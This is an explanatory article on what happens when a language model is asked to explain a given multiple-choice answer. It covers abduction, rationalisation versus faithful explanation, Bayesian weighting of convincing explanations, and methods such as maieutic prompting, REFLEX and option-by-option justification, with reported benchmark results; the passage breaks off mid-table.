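# Making a language model explain a given answer: effects on its multiple-choice reasoning

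## What it means to explain an answer that is already fixed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions, usually by asking the model to pick an option. But a prompt can also name an option and ask the model to explain why it is right. Developers do this on purpose, for example to produce training material or to make a model consider several options in turn. Users can also do it by accident when they reveal which answer they expect. Explaining a given answer may help the model reason, or it may only produce persuasive text, depending largely on the details of the setup.

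One example is the question of why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon after both have lain in the same room all night.

- A. It has cooled to a lower temperature than the wooden one.
- B. It draws heat out of the hand faster.
- C. Wood produces a little heat of its own.
- D. Metal collects moisture from the air.

A prompt can ask, "Which option is right, and why?" or it can say, "The answer is B; explain why." A competent model will probably give much the same explanation of heat conduction either way, and B is correct, since both spoons are at room temperature. The two kinds of prompt can lead to different explanations when the second names A instead. The model might then reach the false conclusion that the metal spoon has cooled further by morning, giving the plausible reason that metal loses heat to the air faster than wood does.

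A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Text from the prompt and text that the model has just written enter the calculation in the same way, so the words "the answer is B" affect every token of the explanation that follows them. In chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its final answer, so the answer can depend on the reasoning. If the prompt already contains the answer, the reasoning can depend on the answer instead.

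### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

Philosophers call reasoning towards an explanation abduction, a term coined by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema: someone observes a surprising fact; if some hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The conclusion is deliberately weak because Peirce had in mind the stage of inquiry at which scientists form hypotheses, before they test them and decide whether to believe them. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot describe how anyone arrives at a new idea, since the hypothesis already appears in the second premise.

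Most philosophers now use "abduction" for something stronger, inference to the best explanation. Under the textbook rule, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), one considers a set of candidate explanations for some evidence and infers that the best one is true. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, wrote that the inference is warranted only if one can reject the alternative hypotheses (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*).

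Inference to the best explanation has a well-known weakness. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best available explanation may only be "the best of a bad lot", because the true one may not have occurred to anyone. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton responded by adding the condition that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right. An ordinary multiple-choice test mostly avoids van Fraassen's problem, since the test writer put the right answer among the options. An instruction to explain B brings the problem back in a worse form, because B is then the only candidate and is selected regardless of its quality.

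The task also differs from Peirce's schema in that the model is told the surprising fact, whereas Peirce's reasoner observes it. If someone says that B is the answer and asks why, "B is the answer" takes the place of the fact, and the model's reason is the hypothesis. This difference hardly matters if the statement comes from a reliable answer key. If it comes from a guess, the model may be explaining a falsehood, and nothing in the schema guards against that. As option A shows, it is usually easy to think of a hypothesis from which a falsehood would follow as a matter of course.

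### Proposing explanations and choosing among them

Disagreement over what abduction is has carried over into research on language models. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) survey more than 60 papers. Some test whether a model can write an explanation and others test whether it can pick one from a list, but both tasks are called abductive reasoning. Following Lipton, they propose treating the tasks as two stages, generation and selection.

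Language models seem to be much better at choosing an explanation than at writing one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets and posed some of the datasets both ways. In one of these, ART, the task is to find an event that connects two observations from a short everyday story. Average accuracy across the models tested was 84.5% when they chose the event and 38.2% when they wrote it. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

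These gaps probably overstate the difference. ART and e-CARE originally offer two options, so guessing would score about half. The written explanations were graded more harshly. Another language model marked each one right or wrong by comparing it with a single reference explanation, so a sound explanation that the reference's writer hadn't thought of could easily fail. In direct comparisons reported in the survey, however, the best models' written explanations for ART beat the human reference 71.3% of the time. The survey considers ART and e-CARE hard to interpret for this reason, and puts more weight on DDXPlus, a dataset of medical cases where the target is the name of a disease. The strongest model had the right disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a supplied list, and 63.0% when it had to come up with the names.

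A model told "The answer is B; explain why" only has to propose an explanation. It doesn't have to compare B with A, C and D, which is the step Harman thought justified the conclusion. The low scores for proposing explanations don't mean that a model will struggle with this request. Those scores measure how often a model finds the intended explanation, and it is easier to find one that reads well.

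### Explanations written with and without the answer

Below, Q is the question, A is the fixed answer (whichever option that is) and E is the explanation. The model writes an answer-free explanation from the question alone. This is a sample from p(E|Q), the probability of each possible explanation given the question. The model writes an answer-conditioned explanation after seeing or stating the answer it must support, which makes it a sample from p(E|Q,A). Prompting for answer-conditioned explanations is called abductive generation, a term from *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), whose prompts ended in phrases such as "True, because".

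If a model's probabilities all fitted together, Bayes' rule would link the two distributions:

p(E|Q,A) = p(E|Q) × p(A|Q,E) / p(A|Q)

In words, fixing the answer takes the explanations the model might have written anyway and gives more weight to those that lead to A. Suppose a model that hasn't been given an answer writes 100 explanations for the spoon question, of which 90 lead to option B and 10 to option A. When asked to explain why A is right, the model writes explanations like those 10. The 90–10 split is evidence about which option is right, since a model that knows some physics will tend to reach the right one. If the prompt gives A as the answer, all 100 explanations end at A and the split disappears. The equation holds only roughly for real models, because the two prompts differ in wording and nothing forces the probabilities to agree.

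The evidence is mixed on whether the two kinds of explanation differ much in practice. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, trained GPT, an early OpenAI model, to explain three-option questions about everyday life. The prompt for what they called reasoning listed the options and ended with "commonsense says", while the prompt for what they called rationalization gave the answer followed by "because". According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining models, the two prompts led to nearly identical explanations, and GPT may not have depended on the answer.

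The human explanations in the same study did depend on the correct answer, because the crowdworkers whom Rajani and colleagues hired to write them as training examples could see it. A separate model, BERT, then answered the questions. Its accuracy on a development set was 63.8% with no explanations, 72.6% with explanations that GPT had written without seeing the answer, and 89.8% with the human explanations. It still reached 84.5% when given the human explanations and the options but not the question. Rajani and colleagues rightly call this an unfair setting, since 58% of the human explanations contained the correct answer outright. Some of the advantage over GPT's explanations may come from better writing. But because BERT did almost as well without the question, it was evidently getting the answer from explanations whose writers had already seen it.

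More recent work looks for subtler dependence. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token. At each point in an explanation they compute the entropy without the answer in view, subtract the entropy with the answer in view, and then average over all the tokens:

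average over t of [ H(next token | Q, E up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, E up to t) ]

A high value means the visible answer makes each next token more predictable. This can happen even if the explanation contains no words from the answer, so a search for copied words would miss it.

In one study, a small Qwen model wrote reasoning for requests from a public chatbot-comparison site, with a finished reply in view. The explanations were placed on a scale whose low end was set by reasoning the model wrote without the reply, and whose high end was set by the reply itself, pasted in where the reasoning should go. Only 38.0% of the explanations fell in the lower half on both the entropy measure and a second measure of how far the reasoning gives the reply away. It isn't clear how much of this carries over to multiple choice, because a whole reply contains far more for the model to use than an answer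 letter such as B.

### Rationalisation and inference

Rajani and colleagues used "rationalization" neutrally, which is common in research on language processing. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) applies the word to any natural-language justification of a model's prediction. An earlier paper on agents and robots, *Rationalization* (2017), distinguishes explanation, which implies an accurate account of how the system decided, from rationalization, which offers what a human would most likely have said in the system's place.

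Philosophers usually use "rationalization" to mean something worse than explaining a fixed answer. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe a person who favours a conclusion for a reason such as self-interest, which then biases their search for justifications. The draft definition in *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015), from the same collaboration, requires that the causes of the belief differ greatly from the grounds the person offers.

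It is doubtful how far self-interest and belief apply to a language model, but the causal part of these definitions is easy to apply. Rationalisation here means giving reasons for a conclusion that those reasons did not produce and could not have changed, whereas inference means reaching a conclusion through reasons that could have led to a different one. The test is what would have happened to the conclusion if the reasons had been different.

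An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other, and neither guarantees that its claims are true.

A model's explanation can be true and still be a rationalisation if the model wrote it to support an answer it was given. For example, a model told that the answer is B may write that metal conducts heat away from the skin faster than wood, so the skin cools more. This is correct, but B was fixed before the explanation began and, provided the model complied with the instruction, no reasoning about physics could have changed the answer to C. Models do sometimes object to an answer in the prompt, and to the extent that a model can do so, its reasons have some influence on the conclusion. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, argues that people, too,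 can be rationalising however sound their justification is.

Whether the explanation is faithful depends on what the reader takes it to explain. It correctly explains why metal feels cold, but it omits the cause of the response's endorsement of B, which is that the prompt gave B as the answer. The model might well have chosen B for the same reason without being given the answer, in which case the explanation describes how it would have answered. The text alone can't show whether this is so. Finding out would require running the model again without the answer, or with a different one, and seeing what changes.

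So an explanation can be a rationalisation and still be true and useful. Someone who didn't know why metal feels cold has now learned the reason. But how far the explanation should raise anyone's confidence in B is still an open question.

### How much a convincing explanation should count

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a convincing explanation should change their confidence in an answer. In an invented example, suppose the reader starts out 40% confident in option B, and the model produces a convincing explanation for an option 90% of the time when the option is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. B is right and the explanation convincing in 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of cases, while B is wrong and the explanation convincing in 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of cases. After seeing a convincing explanation for B, the reader's confidence should therefore rise by three points, to 36 /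 (36 + 48), or about 43%.

If wrong options get convincing explanations only 30% of the time, the 48% becomes 18%, and confidence in B rises to 36 / (36 + 18), or 67%. The explanation could be word for word the same, since the only change is how often the model writes convincing explanations for wrong options.

| Convincing when the option is right | Convincing when it is wrong | Confidence in B after a convincing explanation | Confidence in B after an unconvincing one |
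|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 67% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 40% | 18% |

The last column shows that a failed explanation can be more informative than a successful one. In the first row, a success changes the reader's confidence in the answer by three points, while a failure changes it by fifteen. The more fluent model in the bottom row explains right answers better than the others do, but it explains wrong ones nearly as well, so its successes give the reader almost no information. A model that writes better explanations provides better evidence only if it also widens the gap between right and wrong options.

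Human readers may not adjust by such small amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate how likely it was.

The calculation also shows that, for any scheme in which a model explains a given answer, one first needs to know who or what fixed the answer, because that determines the starting probability, which was 40% here. It may be 99% if the answer came from an answer key and 25% if it was a stranger's guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes a clever arguer hired by whichever box owner pays more to argue that the owner's box contains a diamond. What the arguer writes is evidence only of which owner paid more. The words "the answer is B" can come from a teacher, a hopeful user, an experimenter who has planted an error or the model's own earlier output, and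 the explanation may look the same each time.

It also matters how the explanation is used afterwards. If people only read it and find it convincing, the figure stays at 80%. A procedure that compares the explanation with explanations for the other options, or checks it for contradictions, might reject more of the explanations for wrong answers and lower that figure towards 30%.

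## Explaining both "true" and "false": maieutic prompting

Maieutic prompting checks a model's explanations against one another. Jung and colleagues tested it on text-davinci-001, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and presented it in December 2022 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. The model has to label a statement, such as "War cannot have a tie", true or false. It explains why the statement is true and why it is false, then explains some of its own explanations. A separate program finds which of these statements are most consistent with one another and uses them to determine the answer. The name refers to Socrates' method of questioning people to expose contradictions in their beliefs.

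All of these explanations are answer-conditioned, but the question format supplies both answers without indicating which is correct. Since the model will explain "false" as well as "true", its ability to explain "true" is not evidence that "true" is correct. Any evidence has to come from the checks that follow.

### Reasons to explain both answers

Jung and colleagues started from problems with explanation-first prompting. They gave GPT-3 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, a dataset of yes/no commonsense questions designed to mislead a model, and read its outputs. In 41% of cases, the explanation didn't lead to the answer. In 33%, GPT-3 gave the same label to a statement and its negation, accepting, for example, both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. In 35%, it rejected its own explanation when asked about it separately. For instance, it wrote that butterflies have four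 wings, then denied this, saying they have two on each side. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some outputs had more than one of these problems.

They gave two reasons for expecting answer-conditioned explanations to help. First, a model that explains before answering has to produce relevant text that also distinguishes between the two answers. If it argues for each answer in turn, it only has to support that answer, and it may raise considerations it would otherwise have left out. Second, a model given the label can be more specific, whereas language models otherwise tend to produce bland text that would fit almost anything.

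The spoon question shows how this might work. Asked whether the metal spoon ends up colder than the wooden one, a model might write only that metal feels cold to the touch, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Starting the explanation with "False, because" makes the model more likely to state that objects left in the same room reach the same temperature. But "True, because" can lead it to write something just as specific, such as the earlier argument that metal loses heat faster. Neither reason ensures that the explanations will be true.

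### How the procedure works

GPT-3 first writes three explanations that continue "True, because" and three that continue "False, because". The prompt includes six worked examples, and the program samples the explanations at random so that they differ.

Each explanation is then tested for what Jung and colleagues call logical integrity. The program prompts GPT-3 to judge whether the explanation is true and whether its negation is true. It can form the negation by adding a prefix such as "It is wrong to say that". The explanation passes if GPT-3 labels one version true and the other false. Explanations that GPT-3 consistently labels false also pass, because the method can use them as well as those consistently labeled true.

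When an explanation fails the test, the program treats it as a new statement and has GPT-3 explain why it is true and why it is false. The result is a tree with the original statement at the top. The main experiments stopped at two levels, which allowed at most 18 explanations, six at the first level and twelve at the second. The program then discards any branch that still ends in a failed explanation.

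The program gives weights to what remains. One weight, which Jung and colleagues call belief, measures how firmly GPT-3 holds an explanation E to be true:

belief in E = [ p(True | E) − p(True | not E) ] / [ p(True | E) + p(True | not E) ]

If GPT-3 gives "True" a probability of 0.96 for the explanation and 0.04 for its negation, the belief is 0.92. If it gives 0.96 to both, the belief is zero. An earlier version of the paper left out the subtraction, which changes the size of the weights but not their order.

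The other weight, consistency, measures how closely an explanation is tied to the answer it supports:

consistency of E with A = p(E | Q, A) / [ p(E | Q, A) + p(E | Q, not A) ]

An explanation's consistency with "true" is 0.9 if GPT-3 is nine times as likely to write it after "True, because" as after "False, because", and 0.5 if the model is equally likely to write it after either. By Bayes' rule, this consistency is the probability that GPT-3 wrote a given explanation for "true", assuming both labels were equally likely beforehand.

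This formula only compares an explanation with the statement directly above it in the tree. The best-scoring version of the method replaces the formula with a verifier: RoBERTa, a smaller language model that other researchers had trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The verifier can compare any two statements in the tree, and each relation it finds gets a weight of 1.

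Beliefs and relations now form a list of constraints, such as "EF is true" or "if EF is true, the original statement is false". In a satisfiability problem, the goal is to label every statement true or false so that all the constraints hold. That may be impossible here, because GPT-3's explanations contradict one another. In weighted MAX-SAT, the goal is instead to find the labelling that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. Programs for solving such problems already existed, and *BeliefBank* (2021) had used one to reconcile a language model's answers. People had to write BeliefBank's constraints, whereas maieutic prompting takes them from the explanations.

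### A worked example

For "War cannot have a tie", GPT-3's explanation for "true" (ET) was that a war always has a victor and a loser. Its explanation for "false" (EF) was that many wars have ended without a declared victor. EF passed the integrity test, but ET failed because GPT-3 answered "True" both to ET and to its negation, as shown in Welleck's slides on the method, *Maeutic Prompting* (2022). The program therefore prompted GPT-3 to explain ET in turn. One resulting explanation of why ET is false (ETF) was that it can be unclear who lost.

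Jung and colleagues give the first four weights below. The fifth constraint records that ETF contradicts ET, and its weight of 1 follows from the rule for the verifier's relations. The last two columns compare the best labelling that makes the original statement false with the best one that makes it true.

| Constraint | Weight | Statement false | Statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF is true | 0.92 | satisfied | broken |
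| ETF is true | 0.98 | satisfied | satisfied |
| If ET is true, the statement is true | 1.00 | satisfied | satisfied |
| If EF is true, the statement is false | 1.00 | satisfied | satisfied |
| If ETF is true, ET is false | 1.00 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Total weight satisfied | | 4.90 | 3.98 |

The solver labels the statement false, which is correct. Calling it true would mean giving up EF, at a cost of 0.92.

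In this small tree, the second level does not change the answer. Because ET failed the integrity test, it had no belief weight, and the solver could reject it without penalty even if ETF were absent. A second level matters more when one of its explanations supports the one above it, or when one fails and so removes a branch.

The result also depends on GPT-3's confidence. Suppose ET had passed the test with a belief of 0.95. The program would not have examined it further, and the solver would have had to reject either ET at 0.95 or EF at 0.92. Since the solver has no information about wars beyond these weights, it would have rejected EF and labelled the statement true.

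A larger tree for the same statement shows another weakness. In support of "true", GPT-3 wrote that for one side to win a war, the other must lose. This is correct, and GPT-3 consistently labelled it true, but the solver marked it false. The likely reason is that the verifier wrongly treated it as implying that wars can't be tied, so the solver had to reject it to keep the evidence about wars without a victor. The solver reached the right final answer, but partly by rejecting a true statement.

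### Results against other prompts

Jung and colleagues compared the method with four other ways of prompting the same GPT-3 model. Self-consistency samples many chains of thought and takes a majority vote. Generated knowledge prompting has the model write relevant facts before it answers. The Com2Sense dataset tests everyday common sense, and CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things. The figures are accuracy on the development sets, where guessing would score about 50%.

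| Prompting method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Chain of thought | 61.6% | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| Self-consistency | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Generated knowledge | 61.8% | 59.7% | 75.4% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

The improvement of up to 20% cited in the abstract matches maieutic prompting's lead over chain of thought on CREAK. Its lead over the best competing prompt on each dataset is smaller, at 9 to 11 points, but still large, and it persisted when the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt or their order.

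The method does especially well on pairs of similar statements with opposite answers. Com2Sense has a stricter score that counts a pair only if the model labels both statements correctly. Maieutic prompting scored 68.7% on this measure, while UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained for question answering, scored 51.3%. Their ordinary accuracy was much closer, at 75.0% and 71.3%. One would expect this from a method that filters out explanations whose negation the model also accepts.

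The comparison with other prompts isn't entirely even. Self-consistency and generated knowledge each used 20 explanations per question, slightly more than the largest maieutic tree. But only maieutic prompting queries GPT-3 about each explanation and its negation, and uses a verifier trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled.

### Explanations and checks

Jung and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on Com2Sense again.

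| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% |
| Answer-free explanations | 68.4% |
| Consistency formula in place of the verifier | 65.6% |
| One first-level explanation per label, not three | 62.4% |
| One level of explanations, not two | 61.3% |

When GPT-3 wrote explanations without being shown an answer, and everything else stayed the same, the method still beat the best competing prompt by 6.6 points. Showing GPT-3 the answer added another 4.1 points. This is the study's most direct evidence that answer-conditioned explanations help a model reach the right answer, and the effect is fairly small. The development set has 782 questions, according to *Recursive-Reasoning*, SandipanMajhi's public reimplementation of the method, so 4.1 points is about 32 questions, and chance could account for some of that difference.

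The single-level version scored about the same as self-consistency (61.4%), even though it had answer-conditioned explanations for both labels, the verifier and the solver. So explaining both answers helped GPT-3 little without a second round of questions about the explanations. A plausible reason is that a single-level tree has to discard every explanation that fails the integrity test, which may often leave the solver with very few. Making the tree larger didn't help. The method scored 72.4% with a third level and 72.1% with ten first-level explanations per label. Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to explanations drifting off topic or repeating one another.

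The losses in the table can't be read as shares of the total gain, because the four add up to 32.3 points while the full method beats direct answering by only 14.4. The parts evidently depend on one another. A second level adds little if the first has only one explanation per label, and extra explanations add little without a good way of relating them. The table does support the conclusion that checking accounts for more of the improvement than answer-conditioning does, at least for this model and dataset.

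SandipanMajhi's reimplementation used FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, and came close to the original results on Com2Sense and CREAK, with best runs of 70.3% and 84.0%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its best run was 52.0%, which is close to chance, while the original method scored 60.7%. These figures come from one programmer and are the best of several runs, so they are only weak evidence that the method works with other models.

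### True explanations behind wrong answers

A user would see the explanations that the solver labels true as the reasons for the answer. Jung and colleagues had six language-processing researchers rate these explanations for 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, half of which the method had answered correctly. Raters gave the top grade for factuality only if every one of these explanations for a question was factual. About 65% of the correctly answered questions got that grade, compared with 42% of the wrongly answered ones.

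The method is right on 69.5% of CSQA 2.0 questions. According to the Bayesian calculation in the previous section, a reader who looks up all the surviving explanations and finds them true should become about 78% confident in the answer. If some turn out to be false, confidence should drop to about 58%. Fact-checking the explanations therefore helps, but even when they are all true, the answer has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

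Some of these wrong answers may not be wrong. Jung and colleagues found that many of the questions involved had no clear-cut answer. One was whether the top division in football almost always contains the same clubs. The dataset's label is "true", but the method answered "false" because many teams change division from one year to the next. One explanation that survived was that the league promotes and relegates its member clubs. GPT-3 had written this in support of "true", although it reads more naturally as a reason for "false". An explanation written to support an answer can thus undercut it, and a procedure that checks relations between statements can make use of this where a reader skimming for support might not.

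### From two labels to several options

Jung and colleagues tested only true/false questions. For multiple choice, they suggested turning each option into a statement, running the method on each statement and comparing the total weight of the satisfied constraints. The spoon question would become four statements with up to 72 explanations in total.

The true/false format limits the computation maieutic prompting needs, and it also leaves only one alternative to each answer. An argument against "true" or "false" is therefore an argument for the other, and the consistency formula has an obvious opposite to compare with. In the spoon question, however, rejecting option A leaves B, C and D open, and running the method separately on each of the four options could label two of them true, or none.

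Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Language Models with Rationality* by joining the options in a single problem. Their system, REFLEX, turns each option into a statement and asks the model for premises that would entail it, then for premises behind those premises. It also adds the negation of every statement. The solver must accept at least one option and is penalized for accepting more than one. In one example, the question is whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The model at first accepted both and was more confident about spiders. But its explanation for spiders required them to be rodents, and the solver chose giraffes.

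REFLEX checks whether the model accepts each inference as well as each premise. Kassner and colleagues criticise maieutic prompting for not checking inferences, since it may then rely on one that the model would reject if asked. Such a check might have helped with the explanation about one side having to lose a war.

They tested REFLEX on three multiple-choice science datasets, using Entailer, a model that two of them had helped develop to judge statements and write premises for them. The system's final statements were consistent with about 96% of the applicable inferences, an increase of 8 to 11 points. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one dataset, 74.0% to 75.0% on another and 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

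The rise in consistency is close to guaranteed, because the solver is designed to remove violations. But it resolves a contradiction by rejecting whichever side the model is less confident in, even if that side is true. Kassner and colleagues went through 50 questions that REFLEX had got wrong and attributed about 30% of the errors to false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct. In about another 30%, the model had never generated the explanation it needed. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung, because no explanation mentioned that people have two. This is van Fraassen's bad lot again, because the reason supporting the right answer was missing even though the answer itself was among the options.

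It isn't obvious why maieutic prompting improved accuracy so much when REFLEX hardly improved it. Much of the difference may come from the models' starting points. When GPT-3 answered directly, it was barely better than guessing on some datasets, so there were many errors for a consistency check to catch. The model used with REFLEX was already fairly accurate, and its training had prepared it to judge such statements.

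A solver can also choose among candidate answers without explanations. The system in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) picks exactly one candidate answer for each of a set of related questions, preferring answers that don't contradict one another.

Other researchers have kept the arguments for and against a statement but replaced MAX-SAT with a scoring rule. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes supporting and attacking arguments and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The rule moves the claim's score towards the stronger side, in proportion to the difference. A claim that starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument of strength 0.85 and an attacking one of 0.70, ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 and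 counts as true. The method was about as accurate as direct and chain-of-thought prompting, but it also lets a user trace the verdict to particular arguments and change it by disputing one of them. Freedman and colleagues suggest applying the method to each option in turn, but they too tested only true/false claims. *MArgE* (2025), which draws the arguments from several models, also tests only true/false claims.

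### Negation in current models

Maieutic prompting was designed around a fault common in GPT-3, so its value for models of 2025 and 2026 depends partly on how common that fault still is. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked models short logic questions, such as whether the ground is wet, and then the negated versions. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and two sizes of GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly 92% to 99% of the time. These questions are simpler than those in CSQA 2.0, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's 33% failure rate, but the improvement is probably large.

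Stacked negations are still harder, and they matter here because the prefix "It is wrong to say that" turns "War cannot have a tie" into a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini got both the plain question and its double negative right 84.6% of the time, and the other models did so 92% to 98% of the time. Gu and Chen also found that GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, answered every version correctly for only half of the questions built on nested negation, but this rose to 94% with reasoning turned up.

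Models do much worse when they have to supply an answer instead of a yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models that had completed a prompt correctly were given a negated version that required a different answer. They changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. But the integrity test requires a true/false judgement, so it is closer to the task where current models do well.

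If a current model nearly always passes the integrity test, the tree will rarely grow beyond its first level, leaving only a handful of explanations for each answer, a verifier and a solver. GPT-3 did poorly with a single level, but that is weak evidence about how a more consistent model would do, because such a model would have far fewer explanations to discard. A bigger problem is that the test can't detect a false explanation if the model always accepts it and always rejects its negation. Such an explanation enters the solver with a high weight, and as models contradict themselves less, these errors will probably make up a larger share of those that remain.

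## Justifying every option before judging an answer

Maieutic prompting uses a solver to compare explanations, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, had the model compare them itself to catch wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first answers a multiple-choice question in the ordinary way, giving an answer which stays fixed. It then generates an argument for each option and uses all the arguments together to estimate how likely its original answer is to be right.

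As in maieutic prompting, the model's ability to justify an answer is not evidence that the answer is correct, so any evidence has to come from the final comparison.

### The two prompts

The first prompt, run once per option, gives the model the question and that option, and tells it to reflect on the option and justify it as the correct answer. The second prompt restates the task and asks for as many best guesses as there are options, each with a probability between 0 and 1, and no other text. It lists the justifications as "possible explanations" below the question and the options. The score is the probability the model gives its original answer. Li and colleagues found that the order of the justifications affected this score, so they ran the second prompt twice, once with the order reversed, and took the average.

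In one of their examples, the question is how to repair a torn shirt. Option (a) is to pull the fabric together and sew it, and option (b) is to do the same after turning the shirt inside out. The correct answer is (b), but GPT-3.5 chose (a) and gave it a probability of 0.7 when the prompt included no justifications. It then justified (a) by saying that the instructions were clear and had no unnecessary steps, and (b) by saying that turning the shirt inside out hides the stitches. When the prompt included both justifications, it gave (a) a probability of 0.6 if the justification for (a) came first and 0.3 if it came second, for an average of 0.45.

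Here, the method made the model less confident in a wrong answer. But the model favored whichever option had its justification listed first, so the order mattered at least as much as the arguments did.

### Detecting errors

Li and colleagues mainly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gets three questions right, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because only the order of the scores matters. The model's accuracy is 60% whatever the scores are, so a method can raise AUROC without correcting any answers.

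The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 on three datasets. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options. In SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In HANS, the task is only to judge whether it follows, and the sentence pairs are designed to mislead.

| What the score is based on | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A justification for every option | 83.5% | 77.9% | 69.9% |
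| The same number of ordinary chains of thought | 78.7% | 67.1% | 53.7% |
| Justifications shown one at a time, scores averaged | 80.3% | 68.5% | 54.1% |
| Justifications in one order only | 83.3% | 70.6% | 60.7% |
| No explanations | 69.4% | 63.6% | 53.3% |
| Share of 30 chains of thought that reach the answer | 81.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |

The second row is the most useful comparison because the number of explanations is the same and only their origin differs. Justifications did better on all three datasets. A likely reason is that most chains of thought support the answer the model already favours, so the second prompt contains little support for the other options. However, each dataset had only 300 questions. GPT-3.5 got about 87 of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, so chance could explain much of the 4.8-point gap there, though it is less likely to explain the 16.2-point gap on HANS.

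Showing the model the justifications side by side was just as important. Showing them one at a time removed nearly all of the benefit on HANS and about two-thirds of it on SNLI. This resembles the result for maieutic prompting, where explanations for both answers helped little without a further check.

The last row shows that ordinary chains of thought can be more informative than the second row suggests. On CommonsenseQA, counting how many of 30 chains reached the original answer worked almost as well as the justifications. The count relies on chains reaching different answers, which they no longer do when the prompt fixes the answer. But it did much worse than the justifications on SNLI and HANS, and it needs 30 calls to the model, while the justifications need seven for a five-option question.

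The method's advantage depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. With GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, it scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, barely above the 72.3% with no explanations and well below the 83.1% from counting chains of thought. On HANS, however, GLM-4 scored 82.0% with the method and 66.4% with counting. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro sometimes did not follow the first prompt and instead explained an answer it had picked itself. With GPT-3.5, rewording the first prompt lowered the average score on HANS to 62.7%.

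The method also needs a good list of options. For TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions, Li and colleagues took one candidate answer from GPT-3.5 and another from GLM-4. Justifying both candidates scored 62.3%, about the same as counting chains of thought (62.9%) or using no explanations (61.8%).

### Effects on accuracy

A score that detects errors is useful even if it corrects none, because a system can withhold its least trustworthy answers. When Li and colleagues withheld up to half of GPT-3.5's answers, starting with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest rose by around 10% to 30% on most datasets. They leave open whether the scores can help the model answer more questions correctly. In the shirt example, the average probability of (b) was 0.55, so choosing the higher-scoring option would have fixed the error. But one example is little evidence of how often this would happen.

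In *More Bias, Less Bias*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of BiasPrompting, a method in which a model argues for each option as if it were correct and then chooses an answer with all of this reasoning in view. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on five benchmarks. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, Date Understanding has up to six, and the other three have two.

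| Model and prompt | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | PIQA | Date Understanding | Causal Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, direct answer | 65.1% | 63.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% | 53.5% |
| Mistral, chain of thought | 67.1% | 52.8% | 70.5% | 32.0% | 54.6% |
| Mistral, BiasPrompting | 66.0% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 50.1% | 57.1% | 64.8% | 37.6% | 53.5% |
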